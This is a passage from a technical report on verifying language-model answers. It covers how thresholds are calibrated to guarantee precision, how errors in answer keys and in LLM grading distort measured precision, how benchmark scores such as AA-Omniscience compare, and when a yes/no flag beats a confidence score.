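| NLP4LP | 62 | 32 | 10 | 9 | 90.0% | 28.1% | 16.1% |
| ComplexOR | 17 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 100% | 53.8% | 41.2% |
| IndustryOR | 96 | 44 | 12 | 10 | 83.3% | 22.7% | 12.5% |
| Total | 444 | 326 | 111 | 102 | 91.9% | 31.3% | 25.0% |

With DeepSeek's R1, pooling all the verified answers also gives a precision of about 91%. Average precision was much lower, at 78.5%, and recall was 23.0%. The average gives each problem set equal weight, including ComplexOR, where R1's 66.7% precision probably means that two of three verified answers were right.

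Wrong answers passed mainly when the model misread the description in the same way while translating it and while judging the tests. In a shift-scheduling problem, for instance, it misunderstood "start time" the same way in both steps. The tests also can't reveal a requirement that the translation left out, because they come from the translated problem.

### Checking a claim against a document

Many answers can't be checked with formal rules, but some of these can be checked against a source document. The flag then means only that the document supports the claim. The claim may still be false, for example if the document is an outdated guideline, and a true claim fails the check if the document doesn't mention it.

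Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, use this definition of support. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, on 495 claims from 11 datasets. Keeping only its more confident verdicts made its "supported" label more reliable:

| Share of claims with a confident verdict | Precision of "supported" | Unsupported claims labelled "supported" |
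|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.1% | 23.2% |
| 82.8% | 87.4% | 18.7% |
| 55.8% | 91.3% | 10.7% |
| 35.2% | 97.1% | 2.1% |

The first column includes confident verdicts of "not supported". At the strictest threshold, the published rates imply that Jev labelled only about 69 claims as supported, two of them wrongly. That is about 14% coverage by this report's definition, and the 95% interval for precision is about 90% to 99%.

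The strictest threshold also left two of the 11 datasets with either no supported claims or no unsupported claims, so Do Rosario and Atef excluded both from the average accuracy at that threshold. Jev had done badly on both, so excluding them makes the improvement in average accuracy look larger than it was. The 97.1% pools all the remaining claims, so it is weak evidence of precision on those two datasets.

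Access to the right document can matter more than the model. Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMGATE*, built a system that listens to a conversation and checks claims about traffic law against Florida and Texas statutes and federal case law. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered. A small language model restates the claim, chooses one of five retrieved rules, quotes it and decides whether the two match. Ordinary code turns that decision into the label. A serious error is a supported claim labelled as contradicted, or the reverse. These are the results on 141 claims, which the researchers wrote themselves:

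| Version | Serious errors | Claims labelled supported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | 72% |
| Correct rule always included | 7 | 79% |
| Model chooses the label directly | 13 | 77% |
| Short excerpts instead of whole sections | 15 | 78% |
| No retrieved rules | 20 | 68% |

Without the statutes, the same model made four times as many serious errors while labelling slightly fewer claims. Serious errors also rose from 5 to 20 on 148 claims about allergies when the model lacked the medical guidance that the full system used. In the legal test, giving the model only short excerpts did almost as much harm as removing the statutes, because the definition of a term often appears elsewhere in the same section. When the model chose the label directly, most of its serious errors were true claims that it labelled false, often because they contained words such as "can't" or "only".

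Better retrieval alone would not remove the remaining errors. The system found the right rule for 105 of the 125 claims that had one. Always including the right rule let the system label more claims but didn't reduce serious errors, so most serious errors came from comparing the claim with the rule.

Some systems avoid that comparison by returning text that a person has already approved. *Staged Linguistic Seeding* (Yoon and Park, 2026) describes a customer-service system that either repeats an approved answer word for word or declines to answer. When a language model wrote its own answers from the same approved material, 7% to 13% of them contained unsupported statements, as judged by GPT-4o. Repeating the approved text brought this close to zero. But the system's best match was the wrong entry for 11.9% of test questions about consumer electronics and 7.0% of those about cars. The caller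 then hears an approved answer to a different question, unless the system declines. Wrong matches may be more common with real callers, because the test questions came from the same process as the phrasings in the system's index.

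## Can a precision target be guaranteed in advance?

Yes, under certain conditions a developer can choose a threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of verified answers will be wrong. This requires several hundred questions with known answers, a confidence score that ranks answers well, and future questions of the same kind as the known ones.

The questions with known answers form the *calibration set*. Despite the name, the method doesn't need calibrated scores and doesn't change them. It only picks a threshold:

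1. The finished system answers every calibration question and gives each answer a confidence score.
2. The developer marks the answers right or wrong and sorts them by score.
3. For each candidate threshold, the developer counts the answers at or above it (*n*) and the wrong ones among them (*k*).
4. From *n* and *k*, the developer calculates an upper confidence bound on the selective risk.
5. The lowest threshold whose bound is within the target becomes the system's threshold.

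The observed error rate *k*/*n* isn't enough, because a small sample may contain few errors by luck. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest error rate that could still plausibly have produced so few errors. If δ is the accepted chance of a wrong bound, 5% here, the bound is the value *b* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*

The left side is the probability of *k* or fewer errors in *n* answers when the true error rate is *b*. The table applies it to an invented example with 1,000 calibration questions and a target of 5%.

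| Threshold | Answers accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Bound if only this threshold is tried | Bound if all four are tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 4 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.70 | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 5.8% | 6.4% |

### Trying several thresholds

If a developer calculates four bounds and picks the most convenient one, any of the four could be wrong by chance. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds, which gives each bound a 1.25% chance of error and keeps the total at 5% or less. In the example, this raises the chosen threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers coverage from 40% to 25%.

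Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search. It tests the threshold in the middle of the sorted list, moves to a lower one if the bound is within the target and to a higher one if it isn't, and repeats. With *m* calibration examples, it needs about log₂ *m* tests, so 5,000 examples take 13 tests, each with δ/13. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network was wrong about 6.5% of the time. With a target of 1% error at 99.9% confidence, it answered 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. Their proof sketch treats each threshold as fixed beforehand, although the search chooses the later ones from the data. Testing a list of thresholds fixed in advance avoids this gap.

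*Fixed-sequence testing* doesn't require dividing δ. The developer tests a fixed list of thresholds from strict to lenient and stops at the first failure. A threshold that misses the target can then be chosen only if the first such threshold on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the example, the first three thresholds pass at the full δ, so the developer can use 0.80 after all. The list has to start with a threshold that accepts enough answers. If the first threshold accepted only one answer, the upper bound on the error rate would be 95% even if that answer were right, and testing would stop immediately.

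### How many questions does it take?

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = δ, so *n* = ln δ / ln(1 − *b*). The table gives the number of verified answers needed at 95% confidence for a single threshold chosen in advance.

| Precision to establish | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

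At 35% coverage, getting the minimum of 299 verified answers takes about 855 questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv's correction raises the minimum to 537 verified answers, or about 1,535 questions.

A system's true precision also needs to be higher than the target for it to have a good chance of passing. If its true precision is 99.5%, it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 verified answers without an error.

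The same calculation applies to a verifier that answers only yes or no. For example, GPT-5.4-mini's cross-examination of GPT-5.4 had 97.6% precision on 85 verified answers, but at 95% confidence this shows only that its true precision is at least 92.8%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, *k*/*n* + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*)), but establishing 99% precision with it would take almost 15,000 error-free answers.

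### Results with language models

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI in 2026) applied threshold calibration to language models. It tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The confidence level was 95%, and most error targets were between 15% and 35%. With Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, average recall was 85% at a 15% error target and 100% at a 19% target. Conformal alignment, an older method, had a recall of 49% at the 15% target.

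These averages count recall as zero in any trial where the measured error exceeded the target. This probably explains why recall for Vicuna-13B at a 25% target was 92% with Hoeffding's bound but 79% with Clopper–Pearson, even though Hoeffding's bound is always looser and so can't verify more answers. The Clopper–Pearson version probably exceeded the target in at least about one trial in seven, while the guarantee allows one in 20. Sampling noise in the test questions may account for some of the excess.

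Another possible cause is the search over thresholds. COIN's formal rule allows a threshold only if it and every stricter threshold pass. Taken literally, this rule would certify nothing, because the strictest thresholds accept too few answers to pass. COIN's practical instructions are to choose the most lenient threshold that passes, with no correction for the search.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) tested a similar method on seven models, using semantic entropy as the score and targets from 5% to 25%. They split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. These are some of the results on CommonsenseQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound. Coverage is averaged over the splits where the method found a threshold.

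| Model | Error with no selection | Coverage at 5% target | Splits with no threshold at 5% | Coverage at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 0 | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 57.2% | 0 | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 0 | 60.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 86 | 13.2% |

The first row also shows that COIN's 100% recall was easy to achieve at a 19% error target. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 16.8% of these questions, so a system could meet that target by verifying every answer.

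Dong and Shinnou's theorem divides δ by the number of thresholds, but their experiments omit this correction. They describe the experimental version as fixed-sequence testing, which stops at the first failure, but their algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which searches over pairs of thresholds, also proves its guarantee with a correction but omits it from its main experiments.

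The average error was usually below the target, but an average doesn't show whether the error stayed below the target in 95% of calibrations. For Qwen2.5-7B at the 5% target, the average error was 4.3% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some splits probably exceeded 5%. For Vicuna-13B at the same target, the procedure found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error in those 14 was 5.5%. The guarantee allows this because it limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold across all 100 splits, not just those where it returns one. A threshold that a developer finds only after many failed attempts therefore deserves less trust.

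### Guarantees that sound similar

Standard conformal prediction guarantees only that a set of answers will contain a correct one at a stated rate, so the user may still have to choose among them. The guarantee also covers all questions, so hard questions get longer lists of answers. A selective system would instead give one answer and leave it unverified.

*Conformal risk control* extends the method to other kinds of error, but its usual guarantee requires that a more lenient threshold never reduces the error being measured. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that selective risk doesn't meet this condition, because verifying one more right answer lowers that risk.

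*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) instead controls the share of *all* questions that end with a wrong verified answer, which does meet the condition. With 300 calibration questions and a target of 6.5%, its rule allows at most 18 wrong verified answers. Allowing for one more error on the next question, the expected share is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

On Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, this rule reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8% of all questions, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per problem. This met the target, but the system answered only 16.7% of the questions correctly, so about 26% of its verified answers were wrong.

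Chen and Li's guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. Suppose half of all calibration sets led to a threshold with 0.5% error and the other half to one with 1.5%. The average error would meet a 1% target, but half of developers would deploy a system that misses it. A high-probability guarantee limits that share to 5%, but it doesn't limit how far those systems exceed the target. In Chen and Li's tests, 28 of 36 calibrated settings met their target on the test questions.

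For selective risk, even an average guarantee is hard to obtain. LEC, an earlier method, keeps a running total over the verified calibration answers. With a 10% target, each right answer subtracts 0.1 and each wrong one adds 0.9. LEC then picks the most lenient threshold at which the total is low enough. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where this choice misses the target on average. The paper's replacement method starts from a threshold already shown to be safe and loosens it only slightly. It still doesn't guarantee that the particular threshold a developer ends up with will meet the target.

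### When no threshold meets the target

A threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones only as well as the underlying score does. On FinQA, for example, Qwen3-8B was wrong on 23% of the questions where all its samples agreed, so no threshold on agreement could bring the error rate down to 10%. Using more calibration questions would make the 23% estimate more precise but would not lower the error rate.

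Whether a target is practical can therefore depend on the score. Salem and colleagues calibrated several scores for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge with a 10% target. The probability of the chosen option gave 84.9% coverage, while a linear probe gave 5.0%.

In other cases the score may be good enough, but the system verifies too few answers to prove it. Chen and Li also tried to certify selective risk, using ten candidate thresholds and 90% confidence. With those settings, certifying a risk of at most 10% requires at least 44 verified answers, all correct. They obtained a certificate in 49 of 72 attempts on DAPO, a mathematics set. On the harder Omni-MATH, they obtained only three in 72 attempts, all at a target of 30%.

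### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that future questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. To test what happens when the mix of questions changes, Salem and colleagues set a threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then applied it to a test set in which half the questions were hard. The measured error exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B.

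Even when the mixture did not change, the measured error was 11% and 9%, above the guaranteed limit of 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper–Pearson bound already allows for sample size. The more likely cause is that 100 thresholds were searched without a correction for multiple testing, together with noise in the measured error.

A shift can also reduce coverage. A threshold set on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, verified none of the ARC-Challenge answers from two of the three models.

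A developer who knows the new mix of questions can reweight the calibration questions to match it. If hard questions rise from a third to a half, each hard question counts 1.5 times. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study a stricter guarantee, under which the system must meet both a precision target and a minimum coverage on the new questions. In 1,024 simulated settings, a method that knew the exact weights certified 583 and never violated the guarantee. A method that estimated the weights certified eight. Using estimated values with no allowance for uncertainty led to statistically significant violations in 662 settings. Liu and colleagues also prove that if nothing is known about the weights except a limit on their size, no method can work for every possible shift, however much data it has. When they moved from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about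 news stories, their method certified nothing.

The guarantee covers only the system that answered the calibration questions. Dong and Shinnou's proof requires the model and its sampling settings to stay fixed, so an updated model needs a new calibration. Even a new prompt can break the guarantee. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%, above the 10% target. Recalibration reduced the error rate to 6.7% but lowered coverage from 67% to 36%.

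Wrong labels in the calibration set can make the threshold too strict or too lenient. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% flipped, it fell to 8.5%. Most verified answers were right, so random flips mainly made right answers look wrong, and the method became more cautious. Labels that mark wrong answers as right are more dangerous because they make the threshold too lenient. On TriviaQA, COIN counts an answer as right if its text is similar enough to the reference answer, so its guarantee is about similarity and may not hold for correctness.

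### Differences between groups

A precision guarantee over all questions can hold even when precision is low in one group. Selection can also widen the differences in accuracy between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier became more selective.

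The cause was often a misleading cue. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a model trained on chest X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It can then confidently miss the fluid in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A stricter threshold keeps these errors and rejects less confident answers that may be right. Jones and colleagues also used a training method that requires group labels and makes accuracy similar across groups before selection. With that method, selection improved accuracy for every group.

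Later work has examined which groups lose coverage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so withholding uncertain predictions can add to existing disadvantages. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of image classifiers, proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if their confidence scores have the same distribution. Even with equal coverage, precision could still differ between groups.

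A developer can instead calibrate a separate threshold for each group. The method of Salem and colleagues arranges groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then difficulty levels, and divides δ by the number of groups. It checks a new answer against the threshold of its narrowest group first and tries the broader ones if that fails. These are the results on ARC-Challenge with a 10% target:

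| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Error, one threshold | Error, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

For Qwen and Llama, no group's error rate exceeded the 10% target in any of 500 trials. But the error rates were far below 10%, so the method verified fewer answers than the target allowed. The difficulty levels were bands of the same confidence score that the thresholds apply to, so a single stricter threshold might have worked about as well. On MMLU-Pro, the method verified almost no answers.

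Guaranteeing precision separately for each group also multiplies the data required. To establish 99% precision in each of five groups, with 95% confidence in all five at once, a developer needs at least 459 error-free verified answers per group, or 2,295 in total.

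## When is a claim of near-perfect precision believable?

Saldivar and Slivinski report two precision figures for the 105 answers that their step-checking system, Theoria, verified. Of these answers, 96 matched the answer key, a *strict precision* of 91.4%. Language models reviewed the other nine and found them defensible. Counting those nine as right gives an *adjudicated precision* of 100%.

### The nine disputed answers

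A second review contradicts the 100% figure. Saldivar and Slivinski showed the nine questions to four AI systems, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Each voted for Theoria's answer, the key's answer or neither, once with the answers labelled only A and B and once with their sources identified. An answer needed at least three votes to win.

Theoria's answer won both rounds on two questions, and the key's answer won both on one. The other six had no consistent winner, and the paper calls them ambiguous. On two of the six, no panel member voted for Theoria's answer in either round. On a third, Theoria's answer won three votes to none when the labels were anonymous, but lost to the key's answer two to one when the panel knew the source.

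The precision depends on how one counts these nine answers:

| Rule for the nine mismatches | Right | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all nine as wrong | 96 of 105 | 91.4% | 84.5% to 95.4% |
| Count only the two clear wins as right | 98 of 105 | 93.3% | 86.9% to 96.7% |
| Leave out the six ambiguous questions | 98 of 99 | 99.0% | 94.5% to 99.8% |
| Count all nine as right | 105 of 105 | 100% | 96.5% to 100% |

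The last row can't be correct if the panel was right about the one answer it rejected twice, which Saldivar and Slivinski themselves describe as a clear error. Even if all 105 answers were correct, the underlying error rate could still be as high as 3.5%, or about one answer in 28.

The models compared with Theoria received no such credit. Of the 105 answers each model scored highest, eight of Claude Opus's and seven of GPT-5.5's didn't match the key. Saldivar and Slivinski don't report an adjudicated figure for either model, because a single score leaves no proof to review step by step. But a reviewer can judge whether a final answer is defensible without a proof. Two of Opus's mismatches and four of GPT-5.5's were on questions where Theoria's answer was also credited. If their answers to those questions were the same as Theoria's, equal treatment would raise Opus to 99 out of 105 and GPT-5.5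 to 102, and reviewing the remaining mismatches could raise both further.

The review also checked only the mismatches, which can raise the measured precision but never lower it. Some of the 96 matching answers may be wrong too, if the key contains the same mistake, so a fair review would include a sample of them.

### How wrong keys limit measurement

When precision is high, someone has to adjudicate the mismatches between a system's answers and the answer key, because answer keys contain errors. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a flawless system scores about 97%. In a test with 299 verified answers, the minimum for establishing 99% precision, it would have about nine mismatches. A system that was wrong 1% of the time would appear to be wrong about 4% of the time, and three quarters of its apparent errors would be mistakes in the key.

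If 3% of the answer key is wrong, a score well above 97% would be suspicious. Out of 1,000 verified answers, at most 970 could be both right and marked right. A system that matched the key on 990 must have reproduced at least 20 of the key's mistakes, perhaps because the key was in its training data.

Errors can be far more common than 3%. *HLE-Verified* reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the source of Theoria's test questions. Experts accepted 668 questions unchanged and corrected 1,143, though some corrections affected only the explanation. They left 689 uncertain because settling them would have required unstated assumptions, outside references or further expertise. When a reference answer had a defect, the answer was usually wrong. Wrong answers made up 89% of the answer defects in mathematics.

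One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The task was to say how often proposals are accepted if the same model plays both roles. The answer in the original key was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny numerical differences between chips' operations. In theory the rate is exactly 100%, and the reviewers corrected the key.

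Corrections like this changed the models' scores considerably. On questions where the reviewers changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Its calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on a 0–100 scale. The model had looked overconfident partly because some of its confident, correct answers had been marked wrong. A strict confidence threshold therefore doesn't filter out questions with faulty answer keys, and may even select for them.

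Theoria's questions came from the 668 that the experts accepted unchanged, so its answer key should have been unusually reliable, and many of the nine mismatches may be real errors. But if the panel was right that six of the questions are ambiguous, the expert review missed some flaws. The selection may also have made the test easier, because reviewers compared each reference answer with eight attempts by several models, which could favour questions where models already agree with the key. Precision may therefore be higher on these questions than on other expert questions.

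In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. They cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000, mostly to remove near-duplicates, balance the topics and respect websites' rules on data collection. At one stage, they checked the remaining 1,218 questions against other sources and removed 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted.

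They also replaced many exact numbers in the key with acceptable ranges. One question is how many United Nations volunteers served in 2019. The original key gave 8,282, so an answer of 8,333 counted as wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Changes like this can raise measured precision even when the system's answers stay the same, so a precision figure depends on how wide a range the key accepts.

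Cleaning doesn't remove every error. One of the paper's six sample questions asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and the listed answer is 33.7738, which is the city's longitude. Its latitude is about 14 degrees south.

### Language models as graders

Even with a perfect answer key, a grader has to decide whether each answer matches it, and in most recent experiments the grader is a language model. To find unreliable grades, Haas and colleagues had a model grade each response ten times. They then read the responses whose grades varied most and found that the model was inconsistent about approximate numbers and about right answers with extra information.

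It also had trouble telling wrong answers from refusals. One question asked how many years a television character had worked in his department. The response said the show gives no exact number but makes clear he had been there a very long time. Grading this as wrong lowers precision, while grading it as a refusal lowers coverage. Haas and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions to make such decisions more consistent.

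Agreement between two graders is reassuring but doesn't prove they are right. Theoria's two graders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, agreed on 184 of 185 questions. They used the same prompt and key, so they could have made the same mistakes. The risk is greater in adjudication, where the models decide whether the answer or the key is right. If they share a false belief with the model that wrote the answer, they may approve its error.

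*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* tested whether a grader favours models from its own family by replacing the OpenAI model that extracted factual claims for checking with a DeepSeek model. The ranking of the systems stayed the same. The scores for individual texts agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.82, and they correlated at only 0.55 with an independent model's judgments. A grader that makes mistakes on individual answers may still rank systems correctly, but a claim of near-perfect precision depends on every grade. With 105 verified answers, changing one grade moves precision by almost one percentage point.

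### What each score hides

Two models can have similar precision but very different coverage. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 55.9%. But Gemini attempted 98.9% of the questions and Claude only 35.5%, so Gemini gave almost three times as many right answers.

The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Haas and colleagues measure recall as the share of all questions answered correctly, which gives Gemini an F1 score of 55.6 and Claude 28.3.

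Ranking models by precision can give a very different order from ranking them by F1, which combines precision with recall. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, published in June 2026, had six models explain motor-racing strategy from a complete record of each race, and measured recall as the share of the important facts that a text stated correctly. The two rankings disagreed in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5, but stated only 46% of the important facts and came last by F1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision and the highest F1.

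F1 is still a poor guide for choosing a strict flag, because it gives precision and recall equal weight. A system with 99% precision and 30% recall scores 0.46, while one with 85% precision and 80% recall scores 0.82. Someone who can tolerate only one error in 100 flagged answers needs the first system.

Coverage at a fixed precision, such as the share of questions a system can verify with 99% precision, fits that need better. But it doesn't measure coverage at other precision targets, and which of two systems does better can depend on the target. It also tends to be too optimistic if researchers choose the threshold on the same questions they use to report the result.

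The area under the risk-coverage curve averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It needs a confidence score, so it can't be calculated for a system that gives only yes/no flags. It also mixes a model's accuracy with its ability to rank its answers. A model that is right 95% of the time but has useless confidence scores has a risk of about 5% at every coverage, so its area is about 0.05. A second model that is right only 70% of the time but ranks every right answer above every wrong one has about the same area. The second model could verify 70% of the questions without error, while no threshold would raise the first model's precision above about 95%.

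### Subtracting wrong answers

Other scores deduct points for wrong answers. The best-known example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Models answer without web search, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the score as

score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

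where *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* declined. A model that declines everything scores 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original test.

When a right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and an unanswered question scores zero, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at 50%, which is far too low for a strict flag. On 100 questions, a model with 30 right answers and no wrong ones (100% precision) scores 30, the same as a model with 50 right and 20 wrong (71% precision).

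Version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm removed questions that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so the scores aren't comparable with earlier results. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published figures allow an estimate of precision for two of them, leaving out partially correct answers:

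| Model | Score | Right, share of all questions | Wrong, share of all questions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | about 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 76% |

The scores differ by only eight points, but Claude was wrong more than four times as often. It also gave more right answers than Gemini and had the highest accuracy in the test.

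Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for selective risk. It is *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. A model with 90 right answers, five wrong and five declined has a hallucination rate of 50%, although about 95% of its answers are right. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 had 81%. Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly, and GPT-5 39%. Together, these figures imply that the models were right about equally often when they answered, 42% for Haiku and 44% for GPT-5.

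Published rates for the same model can therefore differ widely. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave Astra a rate of 4.2% and changed it to 2% the same afternoon. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Without the counts and the definition behind each rate, readers can't tell what changed or compare the rates with those from other sources.

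### What a report should state

A claim of 99% precision is believable if it rests on several hundred verified answers, an answer key with very few errors and a fair rule for disputed answers. Readers can judge such a claim from six pieces of information, which the table gives for Theoria's test on expert questions.

| What to report | Theoria's result |
|---|---|
| Counts as well as percentages | 96 of 105 verified answers matched the key |
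| A confidence interval | 84.5% to 95.4% |
| Coverage over all attempts | 105 of 200, or 52.5% |
| Accuracy of the unverified answers | 58 of 80 right, or 72.5% |
| A simple check at the same coverage | 97 of 105 right, using one score from Claude Opus |
| The rule for disputed answers | Language models reviewed Theoria's nine mismatches and credited them all |

The paper's coverage figure for Theoria, 56.8%, excludes the 15 attempts that crashed or were stopped by content filters. Users get no verified answer from these attempts, so they belong in the total. Excluding failed attempts can raise coverage considerably. When Gupta and colleagues ran Theoria with smaller models on GPQA, coverage was 35% over all attempts, but it would have been 56% without those that ended in execution errors.

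The accuracy of unverified answers needs a clear definition too. Saldivar and Slivinski say in one place that 42.5% of the declined answers were wrong, and in another that the solver was wrong on 27.5% of the declined questions. By the first figure, declined answers were five times as likely to be wrong as verified ones. By the second, they were about three times as likely.

Confidence intervals assume independent questions, and near-duplicates break this assumption. The original SimpleQA, for example, had 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded. A model that is bad at these will get many of them wrong, so they provide less information about its overall precision than 119 unrelated questions would.

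Researchers should choose the adjudication rule before they see the results and apply it to every system they compare. Reviewers shouldn't know which answer came from the key, and they should check some of the answers that matched it. If reviewers find a question ambiguous, the researchers can leave it out for all systems and report how many questions they dropped. They should report the strict figure beside the adjudicated one, as Saldivar and Slivinski's paper does, because anyone with the key can reproduce the strict figure.

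## Is a yes/no flag more useful than a number?

A flag is more useful when all users would choose the same threshold, or when the check doesn't produce a probability. A number is more useful when it is accurate and users tolerate different levels of risk. Experiments are less helpful in choosing between them, because showing people an AI system's confidence often changed how they behaved but rarely made their decisions more accurate.

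Saldivar and Slivinski designed Theoria, their step-checking system, to either verify an answer or decline it. They chose this design because a confidence score leaves each user to decide how much risk to accept. A flag allows a simple rule, such as "use the verified answers and send the rest to a colleague". *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) similarly advises designers to turn confidence values into familiar categories or suggested actions, except in settings where people expect statistics.

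Some checks don't produce a probability. The proof checker Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Theoria declines an answer when it can't build a proof that its judges accept, however confident the solver was. Putting a percentage on these outcomes would require measuring separately how often the accepted answers are right.

### Two users with one flag

The main drawback of a flag is that it sets one threshold for everybody. Suppose a student looking for leads will use any answer that is at least 70% likely to be right, while a pharmacist needs 99%. By Chow's rule, the student treats an error as 2⅓ times as bad as a right answer is good, and the pharmacist treats it as 99 times as bad. A system gives them 1,000 answers with accurate scores:

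| Score | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 200 | 199 | 1 |
| 95% | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| 80% | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 30% | 150 | 45 | 105 |

The student uses 650 answers and the pharmacist uses 200 if they can see the scores. The next table shows what happens if they see only a flag and use every verified answer. The net benefit is one point for each right answer, minus 2⅓ points (student) or 99 points (pharmacist) for each wrong one.

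| Flag's threshold | Verified | Wrong | Student's net benefit | Pharmacist's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 650 | 61 | 447 | −5,450 |
| 90% | 400 | 11 | 363 | −700 |
| 99% | 200 | 1 | 197 | 100 |

No single threshold gives both users the 447 and 100 points they would get from the scores. With a 99% threshold, the student loses 390 right answers and avoids only 60 wrong ones. Using the unverified answers as well wouldn't help, because only 69% of them are right. With a 90% threshold, the pharmacist would be better off ignoring the system.

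This comparison assumes accurate scores, but the percentages that models state are often too high. A pharmacist who trusted those percentages would be worse off than one who relied on a strict flag.

### Designs with several levels

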